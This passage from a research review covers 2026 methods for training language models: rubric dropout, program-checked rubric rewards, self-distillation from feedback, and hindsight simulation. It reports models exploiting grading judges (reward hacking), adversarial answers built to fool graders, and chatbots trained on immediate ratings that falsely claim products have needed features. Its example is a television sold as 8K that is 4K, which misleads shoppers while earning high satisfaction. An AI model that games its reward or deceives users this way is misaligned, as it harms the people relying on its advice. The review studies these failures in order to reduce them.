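A model can also keep using a trick if two criteria reward it. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped on only 25% of steps. The researchers therefore tried *block dropout*, which groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the six comparisons they report. The 2.8-point gain came from the second of two pairs of runs on the medical model. In the first pair, block dropout scored 1.1 points lower.

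A version of a method called POW3R, which gives more weight to the criteria on which answers differ most, did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged (27.0% against 28.2% in medicine). The researchers suggest that this weighting may concentrate training on the criteria the policy is learning to exploit. Shao and colleagues also favour criteria on which answers differ, but they keep writing new ones, which may reduce that risk.

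Because Claude is independent, this is the most direct test of whether a repair reduced exploitation of the training judge. But Claude also graded against a rubric, so its scores don't show whether dropout prevents the loss of overall quality that Mahmoud and colleagues found when judges graded without a rubric.

### Using programs to check criteria

A program can prevent some judgement errors by doing part of the judge's work. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for questions about images, such as reading a chart or counting objects. If a criterion concerns a definite value, such as a time or a number, a language model extracts the value from the answer and a program compares it with the correct one. A language model judges the remaining criteria against a reference text.

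The researchers hide the correct value from the extracting model, which might otherwise copy it instead of reading the answer. They also hide the image from both models, which might otherwise solve the question themselves and credit the policy with the result.

They also change how the scores combine. The reward is zero if an answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more. In the earlier example about severe acidosis, the answer recommending five times the right dose tied with the safe answer at 0.66, but it would score zero under this rule. The rule corrects the specification error in a simple weighted sum, but a prompt gives GRPO no learning signal if every answer fails an essential criterion.

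Yu and colleagues built 1,000 faulty answers to look for exploitable errors. Some discussed the question but gave no final answer, and others were deliberate attempts to fool the grader. The last two columns show how often each version of the grader gave undeserved credit.

| Version of the grader | Accuracy on ordinary answers | No final answer | Attempts to fool the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0% | 11.5% | 18.0% |
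| Nothing hidden from the models | 94.6% | 15.7% | 22.4% |
| No program check | 95.3% | 15.1% | 21.2% |

All three versions were about equally accurate on ordinary answers, so a standard accuracy test would have missed the benefit. The improvement was modest, and the full method still gave undeserved credit for 18% of the deliberate attacks. Its error rate on these attacks was higher for criteria that used a program (21.4%) than for those that used a judge (13.7%). The program can compare two values exactly, but it still relies on a language model to find the value in the answer.

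Yu and colleagues then trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model on each of three datasets and compared their method with rewarding only the final answer. Their method had the higher average across 15 benchmarks each time (77.7 against 76.4, 78.1 against 76.4, and 78.2 against 77.4). These results depend less on a judge's preferences than the others do, because fixed rules graded answers such as numbers and formulas, and GPT-4o-mini graded only the open-ended ones.

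The comparison doesn't include an ordinary rubric reward, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the repairs and how much from using a rubric at all. The researchers also chose each run's best checkpoint using the same 15 benchmarks they reported scores on, which probably raised the scores for both methods.

About 61% of the criteria in the grader's training and test data had a value that a program could check. Programs are less useful for catching the faults that rubric training produced in medical answers. A program can check whether an answer recommends 150 mEq, but not whether the rest of the answer is relevant or whether a worried patient could find the warning in it.

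## Learning from written feedback

Rubrics, grades and step labels turn a judgement into numbers before the policy learns from it. A written comment can skip that stage. If someone tells a language model that its program divides by zero, the model can often find the mistake and fix it. Several training methods from 2026 build on this ability and aim to teach the model to get the answer right later without the comment.

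Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced one of the first, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). It has four steps:

1. The policy answers a question.
2. The environment returns feedback, such as the error message from running a program.
3. The same model reads the question together with the feedback, and calculates how likely it would now be to write each token of its original answer.
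4. Training moves the policy's probabilities, calculated without the feedback, towards the new ones.

In the third step, the model acts as a *self-teacher*. It is no more capable than the policy, but its input also includes the feedback. It rescores the old answer instead of writing a new one, so SDPO takes little more computing time than GRPO.

### How a comment changes single tokens

In one of Hübotter and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model returns `list(range(1, n + 1))`, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Python's `range` stops just before its second number, so the answer should have been `range(1, n)`. Given this feedback, the self-teacher penalizes the part that adds 1 but not most of the rest of the program.

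The table uses invented probabilities for the token that follows `range(1, n`.

| Next token | Policy | Self-teacher | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| `+` | 0.90 | 0.20 | −1.50 |
| `)` | 0.08 | 0.75 | +2.24 |
| Anything else | 0.02 | 0.05 | +0.92 |

The last column is the training signal. For question $x$, feedback $f$ and the answer so far $y_{<t}$, the signal for a possible next token $v$ is

$$A_t(v) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

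A positive value makes the token more likely, and a negative value makes it less likely. GRPO, by contrast, would give every token of a failed program, including those in the correct first line, the same negative signal.

SDPO gets these signals by minimising the total KL divergence between the policy and the self-teacher:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \mathrm{sg}[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})]\big)$$

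The divergence is about 1.16 at the position in the table and zero wherever the two sets of probabilities agree. The operator $\mathrm{sg}$ holds the self-teacher fixed during each update. Without it, the model could reduce the loss by learning to ignore the feedback.

The comment never becomes a grade, but the model still has to interpret it, and any misunderstanding enters training as judgement error. Weak models seem to have this problem. SDPO did worse than GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, but improved relative to GRPO as model size increased.

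### Coding and science results

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming-contest problems. The feedback included runtime errors and failed tests. If one of the policy's attempts at a problem had succeeded, the self-teacher also received that solution when it rescored the failed attempts. Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% accuracy with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO, and SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers.

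Both kinds of feedback contributed to accuracy. After 60 training steps, accuracy was 39.9% when the self-teacher received only the error output, 42.6% with only a successful solution and 48.3% with both.

In another experiment, the researchers averaged SDPO's token signals into a single number for each answer. This version still beat GRPO but did worse than the full method. So the feedback helped even when reduced to a score, and placing the signal on particular tokens helped further.

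The second main result is less relevant to written feedback, because the tasks, science questions and tool use, returned only right or wrong. In place of a comment, the self-teacher saw a correct attempt by the same model. SDPO averaged 70.2% across two models, and GRPO averaged 66.6%. About two thirds of the lead comes from one of the ten comparisons, in which Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 80.0% on chemistry with SDPO and 56.7% with GRPO.

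### Critiques from another model

Unlike an error message, which reports what a program did, a critique can also explain why an answer is wrong. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model write critiques of answers by Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller Meta model. The smaller model then tried again.

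In most tests, rewarding both the first and the revised answer in the ordinary way improved the first answer only about as much as training without critiques did. A user without a critic would see only that first answer, so Song and colleagues tried two additions. One trains the policy to give its revised answer to the original question, without the critique. The other trains it to predict the critique.

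The first method weights each revised answer by its reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. Suppose one of four first attempts is right, and all four revisions are right. The first attempts average 0.25, so each revision gets a weight of +0.75. GRPO would subtract the revisions' own average of 1, so each revision would get a weight of 0 and provide no learning signal.

The table shows the quality of first attempts. The writing scores run from 1 to 10.

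| Test | Before training | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, critique and second attempt | Imitating revisions | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path (puzzles) | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500, trained on the DAPO dataset | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
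| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The gains were largest where the test closely resembled the training tasks, as with the puzzles. On MATH500 they were only 2 to 4 points.

Imitating the revisions worked less well when the researchers replaced each critique with a sentence that only marked the answer as correct or incorrect, so the content of the critiques mattered. But the critic was about thirty times the size of the learner, so some of the gain may come from the stronger model's knowledge. People commenting on a frontier model's work will often be less knowledgeable about the subject than the model.

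Unlike SDPO, both methods keep an ordinary reward. If a bad critique leads to a wrong revision, the revision scores below the first attempts' average and training discourages it. This protection is only as reliable as the reward. A program can check a puzzle answer, but the reward in the writing tasks was a score from another model.

### Users' follow-up messages

Chatbot users often give feedback without intending to train a model, when they complain, ask for changes or point out that an answer missed an instruction. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) applies SDPO to these conversations, using the user's next message as feedback on the model's answer. Of the methods here, this one is closest to the usual concerns of alignment, because the comments are about what people want.

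In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and tells the model to answer yes or no. The model says yes but adds a short explanation, and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only." Given this complaint, the self-teacher assigns the explanation a much lower probability, so training discourages it. If the user's next message is unrelated, such as a multiplication problem after a request for an email, the log-ratios stay close to zero and the model learns almost nothing from it.

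The researchers trained on 14,000 real conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from WildFeedback. This dataset contains about 3% of the larger WildChat collection and favours conversations in which users express dissatisfaction or ask for revisions. As a check, they also trained on 14,000 random WildChat conversations. The results are for Qwen3-8B.

| Benchmark | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
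|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, corrected for length | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains from selected conversations were small but consistent, and the conversations needed no labels. Random conversations produced gains so small that they could be due to chance. Results also varied between models. Qwen3-4B improved by 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on Arena-Hard's hard prompts, while two Olmo models improved by at most 2 points on any benchmark.

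The same method can adapt a model to one person. Kleine Buening and colleagues simulated a user who liked short, casual summaries that a beginner could follow. After 50 exchanges, the trained Qwen3-4B beat the original model in more than 85% of comparisons, and after 200 it won more than 95%. When the simulated user's preferences reversed, the model soon adapted. But one larger Qwen model both simulated the user and judged the summaries, so the test shows fast adaptation to that model's simulation of the user.

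Kleine Buening and colleagues also connect the method to the usual idea of a reward. If $o$ is the user's next message, then under idealised assumptions about how users reply and how the model interprets them,

$$\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x, o)}{\pi(y \mid x)} = r(x,y) - \log Z(x,y)$$

where $r$ is the value that this user places on the answer and $Z$ is a normalising term. On those assumptions, training on follow-ups raises the user's own reward without anyone having to write it down. But the user's reward is not always the target. OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o also learned from what users liked, and it became more flattering.

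### The October 2026 re-examination

Hübotter and colleagues report that they trained on all of the LiveCodeBench problems, using half of each problem's tests, and then measured accuracy on the same problems with the full set of tests. This setup can detect a program that passes only the tests used in training, but it can't show whether the model has become better at programming. It also makes one of their comparisons unfair, because their policy beat Claude Sonnet 4's public leaderboard score of 40.5% only after training on the problems.

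In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) split the problems equally between training and testing. They trained three models for 200 steps, with four runs of each method. The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | SDPO, training problems with new tests | SDPO, unseen problems | GRPO, unseen problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
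| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

The model trained with SDPO learned the training problems thoroughly, since its programs for those problems also passed tests it hadn't trained on, but it didn't get better at other problems. It also wrote fewer distinct programs for each training problem than the model trained with GRPO, which suggests that it had settled on particular solutions.

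The original finding replicated at 80 steps, about where Hübotter and colleagues stopped, with SDPO ahead of GRPO on the training problems for all three models. GRPO overtook SDPO after about 160 steps on both Qwen3 models, though not on Olmo, so part of SDPO's advantage was that it learned faster.

SDPO might generalise better from a larger training set. It trained on only about 65 problems, half of the 131, which is very little to learn programming from. But GRPO improved on unseen problems after training on the same set.

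Adhinarta and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on each of five subjects and tested it on all five. The last two columns give the average change, in points, on the four subjects the model was not trained on.

| Training subject | SDPO, same subject | GRPO, same subject | SDPO, other subjects | GRPO, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 52.5% | 51.0% | −12.8 | +1.2 |
| Chemistry | 77.7% | 68.9% | −16.6 | +1.6 |
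| Materials science | 73.5% | 76.2% | −7.1 | +1.2 |
| Physics | 73.1% | 72.4% | −12.5 | +0.9 |
| Tool use | 53.5% | 66.3% | +0.9 | −2.1 |

SDPO and GRPO scored about the same overall on the subject used for training (66.1% and 67.0%), but accuracy on other subjects sometimes fell sharply. After SDPO training on physics, accuracy on tool use fell from 57.9% to an average of 12.5%, with large differences between runs.

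Hübotter and colleagues had tested for this kind of damage and found little. After training on code, the average score on tests of instruction following, chat and knowledge fell from 43.5 to 42.4 with SDPO and to 41.8 with GRPO. The findings may differ because of the subjects chosen for training and testing. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) reports that a model learning several tasks in sequence forgets much more with SDPO than with GRPO.

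In the third test, Adhinarta and colleagues compared the direction of each method's first parameter update on the training problems with the direction of the update GRPO would make on unseen problems. A similarity of 1 means the directions are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite. An ideal self-teacher would raise the probability of every correct answer by the same factor relative to the wrong ones, and imitating it would move the parameters in the same direction as reinforcement learning.

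GRPO's similarity was 0.121 on Qwen3-8B, 0.070 on Qwen3-14B and 0.422 on Olmo-3-7B, while SDPO's was −0.167, 0.013 and 0.062. The comparison covers only the start of training, and using GRPO's update as the standard may favour GRPO. But SDPO's updates were almost identical from run to run, while GRPO's varied widely. The extra detail made the updates more consistent but did not direct them towards better answers on new problems.

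Hübotter and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply by early December 2026. The fullest recent statement of their position is Hübotter's *Rethinking Post-Training with Self-Distillation* (2026), a set of slides from April, six months before the re-examination. The slides describe the aim as making permanent what a model learns from its prompt, and present alignment as one of the method's three uses.

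### What the self-teacher knows and the policy doesn't

Most of the research on what goes wrong concerns on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), a close relative of SDPO. In OPSD, the self-teacher sees a worked solution to a maths problem. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a critical review, reports that this line of research had produced more than two hundred works by August 2026.

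One explanation is that the self-teacher's choices depend on information the policy will never have. Suppose the solution shows that the answer to a problem is 42. The self-teacher may then favour writing "42" after two lines of work. The policy can't see the solution, so it can imitate this only by guessing, or by memorising that this problem goes with 42. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DemoPSD*, express the problem as

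$$I(y_t;\, y^{*} \mid x, y_{<t}) > 0$$

Here $I$ is the information that the hidden solution $y^*$ adds about the next token $y_t$ once the question and the answer so far are known. As long as $I$ is above zero, the policy cannot match the self-teacher, however long it trains. Early in training, the useful part of the signal dominates. Later, the policy increasingly learns shortcuts tied to particular questions, which would explain why SDPO's performance often peaks early and then declines.

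Li and colleagues' fix reduces the self-teacher's influence where it disagrees strongly with the policy. At each token, the training target is a weighted geometric average of the two distributions. If only two tokens are possible, and the self-teacher gives the first 90% while the policy gives it 10%, equal weights set the target at 50%. This method improved accuracy on science questions by up to 4.2% over SDPO and GRPO. The model also maintained its performance on questions outside the training set, while SDPO's performance gradually declined.

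*I-SDPO* (2026) instead treats self-distillation as a temporary support, most useful while all of the policy's attempts at a question fail and the rewards provide no training signal. The method averaged 70.3% on science questions, 4.6 points more than SDPO, but the experiments covered only Qwen3-8B and one benchmark.

Leaked information can't be the full explanation, because in some experiments the solution made hardly any difference. Adhinarta and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to answer maths problems with its thinking mode off. When the self-teacher's thinking mode was on, the policy's average score rose from 19.3% to 33.1% if the self-teacher was given the correct solution, 33.2% if it was given the solution to a different problem, and 44.6% if it was given none. When the self-teacher's thinking mode was off, scores stayed between 19.1% and 20.4%. The gain came from the policy learning to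 think at length, not from the solution.

*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026), a paper from Meta, reports the same pattern. Self-teachers that weren't given solutions often matched or outperformed those that were.

### Fewer expressions of doubt

A model that has seen the solution does not need to hesitate. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured hesitation on 100 maths problems by counting uses of ten words that signal doubt, such as "wait", "perhaps" and "check".

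| What the model saw | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Words of doubt per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Problem and the solution's final write-up | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Problem and the full solution, with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

They then trained the same model on 800 correct answers that it had written while looking at full solutions. Its accuracy on AIME24, a maths competition, fell from 54.8% to 20.2%. Training on 800 correct answers written without help left it at 51.0%. The first set, though correct, taught a confident style that works only for someone who already knows the solution. Its answers were also about a sixth as long, so this comparison alone can't show whether accuracy fell because the model expressed less doubt or because it showed fewer steps. Training the same model with SDPO itself and full solutions reduced its AIME24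 accuracy by about 40%.

Hübotter and colleagues saw the same change and considered it an improvement. In their chemistry example, the GRPO model wrote "Wait" 25 times, wrote that it was going in circles, and got the answer wrong. The SDPO model answered correctly in a response one-seventh as long. Kim and colleagues suggest that both findings can be true, because short, confident reasoning works well on a narrow set of similar questions, while varied or unfamiliar problems require a model to catch its own mistakes.

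Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) provide the best control in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*. They trained a small Qwen3 model with three different teachers and averaged its accuracy over three maths competitions.

| Teacher | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 37.2% |
| Larger model, no solution | 39.2% |
| Larger model with the solution | 35.0% |
| Self-teacher with the solution | 30.8% |

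Showing the larger teacher the solution turned a performance gain into a performance drop. It also changed the teacher's signal for words like "wait" from positive to negative. Performance fell less when the self-teacher saw only the final answer, and the drop was concentrated in long answers. With answers limited to 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as before training or better.

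### Knowing the answer without finding the mistake

SDPO also assumes that a model given information about what went wrong will change its probabilities at the right place in the answer. Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, tested this on wrong answers in which other models had marked the first error. They measured, in standard deviations, how much more the self-teacher's probabilities shifted just after the error than in error-free passages of the same answer. A useful signal would be well above zero.

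| What Qwen3-1.7B saw as self-teacher | Logic puzzles | Easier maths | Harder maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference solution | −0.17 | +0.14 | +0.07 |
| A critique by GPT-5.2 | +0.75 | +0.99 | +0.78 |
| Its own critique | +0.16 | +0.25 | +0.18 |

The solution barely helped the self-teacher react to errors, but a good critique did help, even though GPT-5.2 had written it from the same solution. Maniparambil and colleagues argue that finding a mistake requires searching through the answer and the solution for where they first differ. Rescoring only predicts which token should come next, so it never does this search. A critic searches first and then writes down what it finds.

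Qiu and Agarwal's results fit this account. Their self-teachers, when they had the solution, could often recover from an error in a half-finished answer and solve the problem. But they flagged only 13% to 25.5% of the faulty passages when asked whether the work so far was correct.

This favors comments over solutions, because an error message that names line 73, or a person who quotes the offending sentence, narrows down where the mistake is. But the comment has to be accurate. GPT-5.2's critiques pointed to a spot within five sentences of a marked error in 57% to 67% of the wrong answers, compared with about 20% for Qwen3-1.7B's critiques of its own work.

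### Comments about conduct

Adhinarta and colleagues studied only tasks with checkable answers, and they note that self-distillation has other uses. Their results undermine the claim that SDPO improves reasoning, but they didn't test whether a model can learn from people's remarks about its behavior.

Remarks about conduct may carry over better than a worked solution, which applies to only one problem. A request to make an email more formal expresses a preference that probably applies to the user's next email too, so the policy can act on it without seeing the request again. Kleine Buening and colleagues also measured their gains on prompts that weren't in the training conversations, which the original coding test did not do. But other follow-ups are as specific as a solution. If a user replies that the meeting has moved to Friday, the self-teacher will prefer "Friday", and training on that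 preference teaches the policy to guess a day it hasn't been told.

The loss of expressed doubt could matter more in training on user follow-ups than in maths. A user who replies "just give me the answer" makes the self-teacher less likely to write caveats. Leaving them out is harmless when the question is trivial, but a caveat in a medical answer may warn about a drug interaction. None of these studies measured whether training on follow-ups makes models overconfident.

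Users can also be wrong. Suppose a model says that the capital of Australia is Canberra and the user replies "No, it's Sydney." If the reply barely changes the probability the self-teacher gives "Canberra", the log-ratio stays near zero and no harm follows. If the reply lowers that probability, training makes the correct answer less likely for everyone. The method therefore works best on a model that already defers to users only when it should, which is part of what alignment training is supposed to teach. Errors are also harder to trace than with a rubric, whose criteria a developer can read, because the standard here is the model's own reaction to a message, spread over thousands of tokens.

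Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that follow-ups may reward evasive or misleading answers, that users could deliberately steer a model towards unsafe behaviour, and that the method can't distinguish good signals from hostile ones. They suggest giving the self-teacher written principles for interpreting feedback, which would bring back the problem of choosing the right principles. The five benchmarks in their main results cover chat quality, instruction following, writing, maths, code and knowledge, but none would show whether a model had learned to agree with mistaken users. A direct test would mix false corrections into the training conversations and then ask the model the same questions in new conversations.

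## Judging advice after its consequences are known

Users often send a follow-up message before they have acted on the answer. Someone who buys a television on a chatbot's advice may thank the chatbot at once and discover a problem only when the television arrives. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) try to address this with Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, which shows the rater a simulated outcome of the advice before asking for feedback.

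### How advice distorts its own rating

In one example, a shopper needs an 8K television and can see only the prices of three sets: $1,021 for A, $1,816 for B and $1,486 for C. The chatbot also has a list of features showing that all three are 4K. A model trained on immediate feedback gave the false answer below, and a model trained with hindsight gave the true one. The ratings are illustrative.

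| | False answer | True answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's claim | A and C have 8K resolution | None of the three has it |
| Shopper's decision | Buys A | Buys nothing |
| Rating at the end of the conversation | High | Lower |
| Outcome | The television is 4K | No purchase |
| Rating after the outcome | Low | Higher |

A shopper who rates the conversation immediately has to predict how the purchase will turn out, based mainly on the chatbot's claim. Asking for a rating then is a specification error, because even a careful shopper with plenty of time to think could not yet check the outcome. The thumbs-up clicks used in OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o also recorded what users thought of a reply before they had experienced its results.

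Suppose the conversation ends at step $k$ and the user then acts for $N$ more steps. The value of what follows is

$$U = \sum_{t=k}^{k+N} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

where $r$ is what the user gains from action $a_t$ when the world is in state $s_t$, and $\gamma$ discounts later gains. Let $EU(s,z)$ be the expected value of $U$ if the world is in state $s$ and the user leaves the conversation in state of mind $z$. *Foresight value* and *hindsight value* are then

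$$\overrightarrow{V}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \overleftarrow{V}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

In both formulas, the user's state of mind affects what the user does. In the first formula, it also affects $b$, the user's belief about the world. The second formula replaces $b$ with $P^W$, a simulator's belief.

A suitable television counts as +1, an unsuitable one as −1 and no purchase as 0. If the false answer leaves the shopper 95% sure that A has 8K resolution, its foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. If the simulator puts the probability at 5%, its hindsight value is −0.9. The true answer scores 0 either way, so using the simulator's probability instead of the shopper's reverses which answer is preferred.

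### Can a model simulate the outcomes?

Real outcomes take time, and letting people act on bad advice to collect data is ethically problematic, so Liang and colleagues simulate the outcomes. A simulator can be wrong, but it can assess the television without reading the conversation, so the wording of the chatbot's answer won't make its prediction for option A more favorable. They conclude that the policy gains nothing from raising false hopes, even if the simulated outcomes come from the policy's own model of the world.

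A later experiment in *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives some support for using the policy's own picture. It tested how Llama-3-8B described the cheapest of three products before and after training on immediate feedback. The share of answers claiming that the product had the feature a shopper wanted rose from 20.9% to 84.5% when the model had no information about the feature, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when its information showed that the feature was missing.

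The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, and these estimates changed much less than the model's claims did. A simulator built from the same model could therefore still use information that the model had stopped reporting to shoppers.

However, the answer still determines what the shopper buys. Suppose the simulator gives option A a probability $q$ of having 8K resolution. Persuading the shopper to buy it then has an expected reward of $q - (1-q) = 2q - 1$, compared with 0 for the true answer. If $q$ is 0.7, the false answer gets 0.4, so training rewards it. The policy can learn which products the simulator overrates and steer shoppers towards them without influencing the simulator. If the model simulates the outcomes itself, the simulation will confirm its mistaken beliefs. Hindsight then discourages claims the model has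 reason to think are false, but doesn't correct errors it is unaware of.

The argument also assumes that the user's wants are fixed. A chatbot might tell the shopper that nobody can see the difference between 4K and 8K. If the shopper comes to agree, they will be happy with the 4K television and the hindsight rating will be high, whether the chatbot gave sound advice or talked them out of a real need. The rater also sees the conversation alongside the outcome, so a charming chatbot can still be rated more leniently.

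Farquhar and colleagues took the opposite approach in MONA, where an overseer approves each action before seeing its results, to avoid rewarding good results reached by hidden means. Judging advice in hindsight removes the reward for raising false expectations, but it gives the policy an incentive to influence what users later do and want.

Liang and colleagues also prove that a rater who sees far enough ahead will make nearly the same choices as one who sees everything. Looking $N$ steps ahead leaves an error in the difference between two outcomes of at most

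$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline r)}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards at one step. If rewards run from −1 to 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the limit is 18 for $N = 0$ and about 0.09 for $N = 50$. The proof covers how far the rater can see, not mistakes by the simulator. It also depends on discounting. With the same $\gamma$, a harm that arrives at step 50 counts for only 0.5% as much as the same harm at the start, so the theorem offers little comfort to anyone worried about late harms.

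### Satisfaction and true utility

Liang and colleagues tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. In the shopping experiments, the policies were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and a much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the user. The simulated user talked to chatbots from two stores, decided what to buy from each and then chose the store with the better service. For hindsight training, it learned the outcome before choosing between the stores. The researchers collected 11,000 of these choices for each policy, used 10,000 for training and tested the trained policies on 1,200 other scenarios.

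The larger model supplied the feedback for both methods. The comparison therefore isolates the timing of the judgement, but its "RLHF" baseline contains no human labels.

The researchers measured *true utility* from the purchase itself. A product without the required feature scores −1, no purchase scores 0, and a product with the feature scores 1. If the shopper also wants a low price, a product with the feature instead scores the lowest price among such products divided by the price paid. For example, if the shopper needs 8K resolution and the two televisions that have it cost $1,438 and $1,860, the more expensive one scores 0.77.

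With *partial hindsight*, the simulated user received limited information about the outcome, such as whether the purchased product had the required feature, and with *oracle hindsight* it received all the information. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

| Training algorithm | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
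| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Oracle hindsight | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Oracle hindsight | 0.31 | 0.24 |

Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated shoppers bought something without the feature they needed. They were almost perfectly satisfied with the service. During training on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose steadily while utility fell, the same pattern that Gao and colleagues found with proxy and gold scores. The utility of 0.18 is low partly because some scenarios offer no suitable product, and the best possible score in those is 0.

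These results are stronger evidence for hindsight than for imperfect simulation. In the first version of the paper, Liang and colleagues say the system gives the rater "ground truth information about the outcome" after the purchase. A simulator with access to the true features can't overrate a product, so this set-up excludes the case where $q$ is 0.7.

### The human study

The researchers then recruited 200 people online to shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO. Each person had one scenario with a stated requirement and could ask the chatbot about the feature and the price. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. The researchers measured regret by whether buyers then chose to keep or return the product.

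| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those could not have told which chatbot was misleading people. The measured outcome was also whether the product really had the feature, so this is the best evidence that training on simulated feedback can help real users.

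However, the effective sample is smaller than the number of participants, because the study used ten scenarios with answers written in advance, and the ten people assigned to the same chatbot and scenario read the same claims. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback gave false information in eight of the ten scenarios, and the other chatbot gave none. The significance tests compare individual participants, so their *p*-values, some as low as $4 \times 10^{-9}$, probably overstate the certainty of the results. Participants also did not spend their own money.

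In a separate check on the simulated user, 30 people judged each of ten training scenarios. Llama-3.1-70B chose the same store as the human majority in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. The ten matching store choices are encouraging but not conclusive, because a simulator that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still match it in all ten scenarios about 6% of the time.

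Liang and colleagues also tested whether the effects carried over to other tasks. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to draw out common falsehoods, training only on the shopping task with immediate feedback made both Llama models less accurate, while training with partial hindsight made them more accurate. The 2026 version adds HaluEval, a test of made-up information, and TrustLLM, a broader set of trustworthiness tests, and the hindsight models also beat the baselines on these. This suggests that the models learned something about honesty that applies beyond shopping, but a test with an answer key can't show whether they would give good advice where no key exists.

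### Harms that the rating misses

Partial hindsight failed in one of the researchers' examples. A shopper wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A had them for $950 and option B for $770, but the hindsight-trained model named A as the only suitable one. A shopper who buys A finds that the racks adjust and never learns that B would have saved $180, so the rating doesn't penalize the chatbot for omitting B. Oracle hindsight could reveal the cheaper option in a simulation, but real buyers seldom find out about the options they turned down.

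Liang and colleagues expect hindsight to improve as models get better at predicting consequences, because it requires the simulator to make accurate predictions, not to be well-intentioned. Better prediction would reduce the simulator's mistakes, but developers would still have to decide which consequences to simulate and whose interests to count. Even months later, a landlord might be delighted with a chatbot's letter that frightened a tenant into leaving. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that training for each user's satisfaction misses most effects on other people.

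Hindsight also fails if bad advice damages the user's ability to recognise that it was bad. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe risk was of distorted beliefs, and it appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

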